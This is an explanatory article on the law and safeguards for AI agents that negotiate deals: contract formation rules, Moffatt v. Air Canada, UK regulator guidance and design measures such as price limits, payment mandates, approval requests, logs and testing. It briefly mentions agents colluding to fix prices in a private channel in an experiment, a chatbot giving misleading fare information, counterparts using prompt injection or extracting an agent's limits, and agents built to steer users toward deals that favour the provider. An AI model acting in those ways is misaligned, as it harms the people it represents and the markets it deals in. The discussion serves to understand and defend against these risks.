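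People already differ in how well they bargain, and Sharp and colleagues note that societies accept large differences in access to lawyers and financial advisers. Many people would rather pay than negotiate, and presumably often accept the first price. Even a mediocre agent could help them, and might shrink the gap between them and confident hagglers. But a skilled human haggler can handle only a few deals at a time, while someone with enough money can run thousands of agents.

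*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* leaves open whether inequality between agents would be worse than existing kinds of inequality, and adds that agents could weaken online platforms' power over their users. The inequality claim depends on comparing what rich and poor buyers pay with and without agents, which experiments so far haven't done.

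## Who answers for an agent's deal, and which safeguards work?

People and companies generally have to honour the deals that their negotiation agents make, even if nobody read the terms first. Lawmakers settled this for simpler software long before language models could bargain. The law is much less clear about what an agent's provider owes the principal when a deal goes wrong, so the principal depends heavily on safeguards in the software.

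### When an agent's agreement is binding

In the United States, the main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted it. New York's own law on electronic signatures doesn't mention electronic agents, though a federal statute with rules similar to the Act's may cover them.

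Under the Act, an electronic agent is a program that can start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing it. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* allows two such programs to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. If a buyer's agent agrees overnight to pay $60 for a bicycle, the buyer owes $60.

A contract normally requires both sides to intend it, and it is doubtful that software intends anything. According to the Act's official comment, the intention comes from "the programing and use of the machine". Proskauer points out that the developer programs the agent but someone else uses it, and the two may want different things. For example, a developer might build an agent to favour a retailer that pays the developer. The Act's drafters expected that programs might one day act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition.

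The Act also protects people who make a mistake while dealing with a company's agent. A customer who types $600 instead of $60, for example, can undo the deal if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The customer must also report the error promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. A company can't remove this right by contract, but it can keep customers from undoing deals this way by adding a confirmation step. Someone whose own agent makes the mistake usually has to rely on general contract law.

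### Deals that nobody expected

The UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 as a template for national legislatures. Under Article 7, an agent's action counts as the action of whoever used the system for that purpose, unless the parties agreed on another way to attribute actions. This applies even if the result was unexpected. In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) suggests that courts look at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

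Article 8, which countries can leave out, lets the principal escape some deals. The counterpart can't rely on an agent's action if the principal could not reasonably have expected it and the counterpart knew or should have known that the principal didn't expect it.

If a shop's agent offers a $400 bicycle for $4, the shop has a good argument for cancelling the sale, because any buyer should suspect an error. But if a buyer's agent with a limit of $70 pays $90 for a bicycle that usually costs $90, the seller has no reason to suspect an error, and the sale would probably stand. The buyer would have a better case if the agent had revealed the limit before accepting, although revealing it is normally a bargaining mistake. A counterpart that used prompt injection to get the deal could hardly claim that it had no reason to suspect an error.

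Article 8 doesn't specify which side has to prove what the principal could have expected. But as researchers publish more evidence that agents overspend, courts may find it harder to accept that an overspend was unforeseeable.

Businesses can also settle these questions in advance, since both articles apply only if the parties have not agreed otherwise. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard terms for this purpose for the European Law Institute (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, 2026). The institute has not yet approved them, but in 2025 it adopted model rules on digital assistants that make contracts for consumers.

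### Why software is not an agent in the legal sense

A human agent, such as an estate agent or a lawyer, owes the client loyalty and can be sued for breaking that duty, but software can't owe a duty or pay damages. UNCITRAL calls automated systems "tools with no independent will or legal personality". It avoided the word "decision" in its rule on their actions.

This is simple for the counterpart, who can hold the tool's user to the deal, but it may leave the user with less protection. In one of Proskauer's examples, a user asks for running shoes under $100 and the agent buys a pair for £250. The user may have to pay the shop and then try to recover the money from the developer. But the terms of service for early AI assistant devices generally disclaimed responsibility for what the product did and required users to cover claims arising from its use. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such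 terms if they are hidden or grossly unfair. The UN model law doesn't cover the relationship between users and providers.

It is also unclear what happens when software exceeds its authority. A seller who knows that a human agent may spend no more than $70 normally can't hold the client to a price of $90. But if software is only a tool, a court might treat the purchase as the user's own act, like a mistaken click. Article 8 could lead to the same result as the rule for human agents, but only in countries that adopt it.

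American states have had rules for more than two decades on whether an agent's deal is a contract. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic's AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that legal frameworks for models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". That conclusion is too strong on whether a contract exists, but closer to the truth on an agent's loyalty and on who pays when it makes a mistake.

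### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case about a company's chatbot involved wrong information, not bargaining. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out applications after travel.

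Moffatt bought two flights, applied within the 90 days and was refused. An Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers, a member of British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, ruled for Moffatt.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, which he called remarkable. He reasoned that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. He also saw no reason why customers should check one part of the website against another.

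Moffatt had paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars, and Rivers calculated that the discounted flights would have cost $979.48. He awarded the difference of $650.88, plus interest and fees.

The Air Canada ruling is not a court decision, as Business Law Today acknowledges. The airline also explained nothing about how its chatbot worked and didn't produce the contract terms it relied on, so a better-prepared company might do better.

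The reasoning still matters for agents that bargain, because a court could apply the same test to them without deciding whether software can lie. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a misleading statement, a lack of reasonable care, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. The speaker must also owe the listener a duty of care, and Rivers found that a business owes one to its customer. The claim did not require proof that the chatbot meant to deceive.

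Suppose a shop's agent falsely tells a customer that another buyer has offered $60 for a bicycle, and the customer pays $60. The customer has a plausible legal claim. If the agent had instead falsely said "I can't go below $60", the customer would find it harder to show that relying on the statement was reasonable, because people expect sellers to bluff. They may not expect this from a customer-service chatbot, though.

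Proving a loss could also be difficult. Rivers noted that damages are generally the difference between the price paid and the market value. If the customer paid $60 for the bicycle and it was worth $60, that difference is zero, even if the shop would have accepted $45. The customer would then have to argue for a different measure of damages.

### What British regulators expect

*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), covers uses such as answering consumers' queries and processing refunds, but its principles extend to haggling. The CMA holds a business responsible if an agent it uses does something illegal. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, notes that this applies even if another company designed or supplied the agent.

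The CMA's guidance is not legally binding, according to RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), but the consumer law behind it is, and that law applies equally to human and AI representatives. Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026) warns of fines of up to 10% of a company's annual global turnover.

The CMA asks businesses to consider whether an agent needs a label so that customers don't think they are dealing with a person, Taylor Wessing reports, but it doesn't tell them to label every agent. In the 2019 experiment with sales calls, customers bought far less when chatbots identified themselves. This gives companies a reason not to label their agents, but it is also evidence that customers care, which makes leaving out the label harder to defend. Even a label such as "AI assistant" doesn't show that the assistant is bargaining.

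According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI and consumer markets*, companies could design consumers' agents to steer users towards deals that benefit the company. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* examines how the law applies to such agents.

The CMA has also warned that agents could collude or exchange information even if the people behind them never explicitly agreed to it, according to Greenberg Traurig. A company whose agents fix prices in a private channel, as Anthropic's did in an experiment, therefore shouldn't count on the defence that no employee took part. But the warning is not a ruling, and it doesn't settle whether it is illegal for agents to match each other's prices without communicating.

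If one vendor's software negotiates for several competing suppliers, it could pass their prices between them. Companies can reduce this risk by requiring the vendor to keep each client's data separate. A buyer's agent that tells one supplier about another's lower quote, however, is bargaining in the usual way.

### What Anthropic reportedly asked law firms

In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how agents should negotiate for people. According to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese account of the report, two unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking said Anthropic wanted to learn how lawyers serve a client while respecting a fair outcome. Anthropic declined to comment.

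Lawyers are an imperfect model for negotiating agents. They must not lie about material facts, but they usually have no duty to get the other side a fair deal. When an agent gives something up for fairness, its principal bears the loss. In Anthropic's book-swapping experiment, some cooperative agents knowingly accepted books that their principals had ranked lower so that everyone would get one.

Colliander (2026) reports in *AI ska förhandla din lön* that the researchers in that experiment told half the agents to be ruthless and the other half to help everyone get a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. A worse book is a small sacrifice among colleagues, but someone negotiating a salary may want to decide how much to give up. An agent could ask about this before it starts.

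Anthropic is also reportedly considering how often an agent should consult its user and how far it should distrust other agents without becoming paranoid. An agent that believes every claim will pay more because of invented quotes, but too much distrust may make it miss a useful trade. Agents can make simple checks, such as asking for a rival quote in writing, and can verify each other's identity. Albayaydh and Zhao note that Google's Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for communication between agents, supports signed identity cards. These make impersonation harder, but an agent with a genuine card can still lie.

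Another unnamed source said Anthropic had explored having users sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Colliander compares it to a power of attorney. Such a document could help prove what the user authorised, but a seller who has never seen it may still be able to enforce a deal that breaks its rules.

Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers have suggested applying other rules for human representatives to AI agents. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers have to pass licensing exams. AI agents might need similar certification, along with a test of whether they have understood their client.

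### A $60 limit and a $70 limit

Companies and users can limit what an agent can do without waiting for new laws. The most reliable limit is a short program outside the language model that checks every binding offer or acceptance before it goes out.

Suppose a buyer would pay up to $70 for a bicycle. The agent may agree to a price of up to $60 on its own but must ask the buyer before agreeing to more, and the program blocks any price above $70.

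| Price | What happens | Buyer's gain if the deal goes through |
|---|---|---|
| $45 | The agent can accept | $25 |
| $60 | The agent can accept | $10 |
| $65 | The agent must ask | $5 |
| $90 | The program blocks the deal | A loss of $20 |

However persuasive the seller is, the agent can't spend more than $60 without approval or more than $70 at all. But if the seller would have taken $45, an agent that pays $60 has wasted $15 without breaking any rule. To prevent this, the program could require several quotes or a price search before the agent commits, a step that helped in Project Vend.

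A limit on each purchase also doesn't cap total spending. An agent that buys ten bicycles at $60 each can spend $600 without asking for approval, so the program should limit the total and the number of purchases too.

A price limit can also block good deals. If delivery is worth $15 to the buyer, a delivered bicycle at $72 leaves the buyer $13 better off, compared with $10 for one at $60 without delivery. The program would still block the $72 offer. It could instead compare each price with the value of everything included, but then someone has to estimate what delivery is worth, and a wrong estimate could lead the program to block good deals or allow bad ones.

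More elaborate checks can cover the negotiation itself. Albayaydh and Zhao built a program that sits between two agents and checks each message against the rules of the negotiation before delivering it. This made the outcomes more consistent for both models they tested. Consistency helps a company plan, but it doesn't mean either side gets a better price.

### Keeping the limit out of the conversation

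A language model can't reveal a number it never received. The developer can give the buyer's limits only to the program that checks prices, and give the model that writes to the seller only the next approved offer. This works well when a formula sets the price, because the model then doesn't need the limits.

The seller may still work out the limits. If the agent accepts $59 immediately but always pauses at $61 to "check something", a patient seller will learn that $60 is the point at which it has to ask, and may hold out for exactly $60. To hide this, the agent could pause before every acceptance, or send some cheaper deals for approval too. But a model that doesn't know its principal's limits or priorities will also find it harder to suggest useful trades when a deal has many terms.

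A signed payment mandate adds a check outside the agent. The user digitally signs a statement of what the agent may buy, how much it may spend and when the permission expires. The payment company rejects any payment that doesn't match the statement. This protects the user's money even if someone takes control of the agent, and the seller doesn't need to see the limit.

But checking a mandate only at payment is too late to stop a bad contract. If an agent agrees to pay $90 and the payment company then refuses to release more than $70, the buyer may still owe the seller $90. The agent's software also needs to check the limit before it accepts a deal.

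### When is an approval request worth the trouble?

Approval requests catch mistakes that a fixed limit misses, such as a cheap bicycle in the wrong size. But each one takes up some of the time that the principal wanted to save. Suppose each request takes $2 worth of the buyer's attention. One in ten concerns a bad deal, the buyer spots 80% of those, and refusing one saves $15 on average. The expected benefit of a request is

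0.1 × 0.8 × $15 = $1.20

so asking costs more than it saves. If the agent is buying a car and refusing a bad deal saves $1,500, the benefit is $120, and asking is clearly worthwhile.

The benefit shrinks if people stop reading the approval requests. Proskauer warns that users who get used to an agent may approve transactions without checking them carefully. If the buyer spots only 20% of bad deals, a request about a bicycle is worth 30 cents. More requests could make each one less effective.

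An agent can ask for approval less often and more usefully by collecting several offers and presenting the best ones together. For cheap purchases that the buyer can return, it may be enough to report them afterwards. The seller may also find another buyer while the agent waits for approval. And people don't always improve an agent's choices, as the chip-trading study that compared advice with delegation showed.

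Approval also affects who bears the blame. Someone who approved a price of $65 will struggle to argue later that the agent acted unexpectedly, even if they barely looked at the request. Companies therefore have a reason to ask for approval even when it does little to protect the user. A request protects the user better if it shows the total price, the important terms and at least one alternative.

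### Logs and tests

Logs help after something goes wrong. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and without it the case would have been much harder to prove. For a negotiation agent, a useful log includes every message and offer, the agent's limits at the time, any approvals and the version of the model. UNCITRAL mentions operation logs as information that other laws might require companies to disclose. But logs can contain addresses and private limits, so companies need to restrict who can read them. Logs also don't fully show why a language model accepted a particular offer.

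Testing can find problems before they cost anyone money. Tests should include sellers who ask for the agent's price limit, planted instructions, principals who change their minds and negotiations the agent should walk away from. Companies need to repeat the tests whenever they change the model, because a new one may behave differently. Albayaydh and Zhao tested two models in an auction where bidders do best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to them. One model did so in all 30 trials, and the other did so in only one.

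Passing every test doesn't prove that an agent is safe. If an agent makes no serious mistakes in 300 independent tests, its true error rate could still be about 1%, because an agent that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). At a 1% error rate, 2,000 negotiations would lead to about 20 serious mistakes. The real number could be higher, because people who find a weakness in an agent can use it again and tell others about it.
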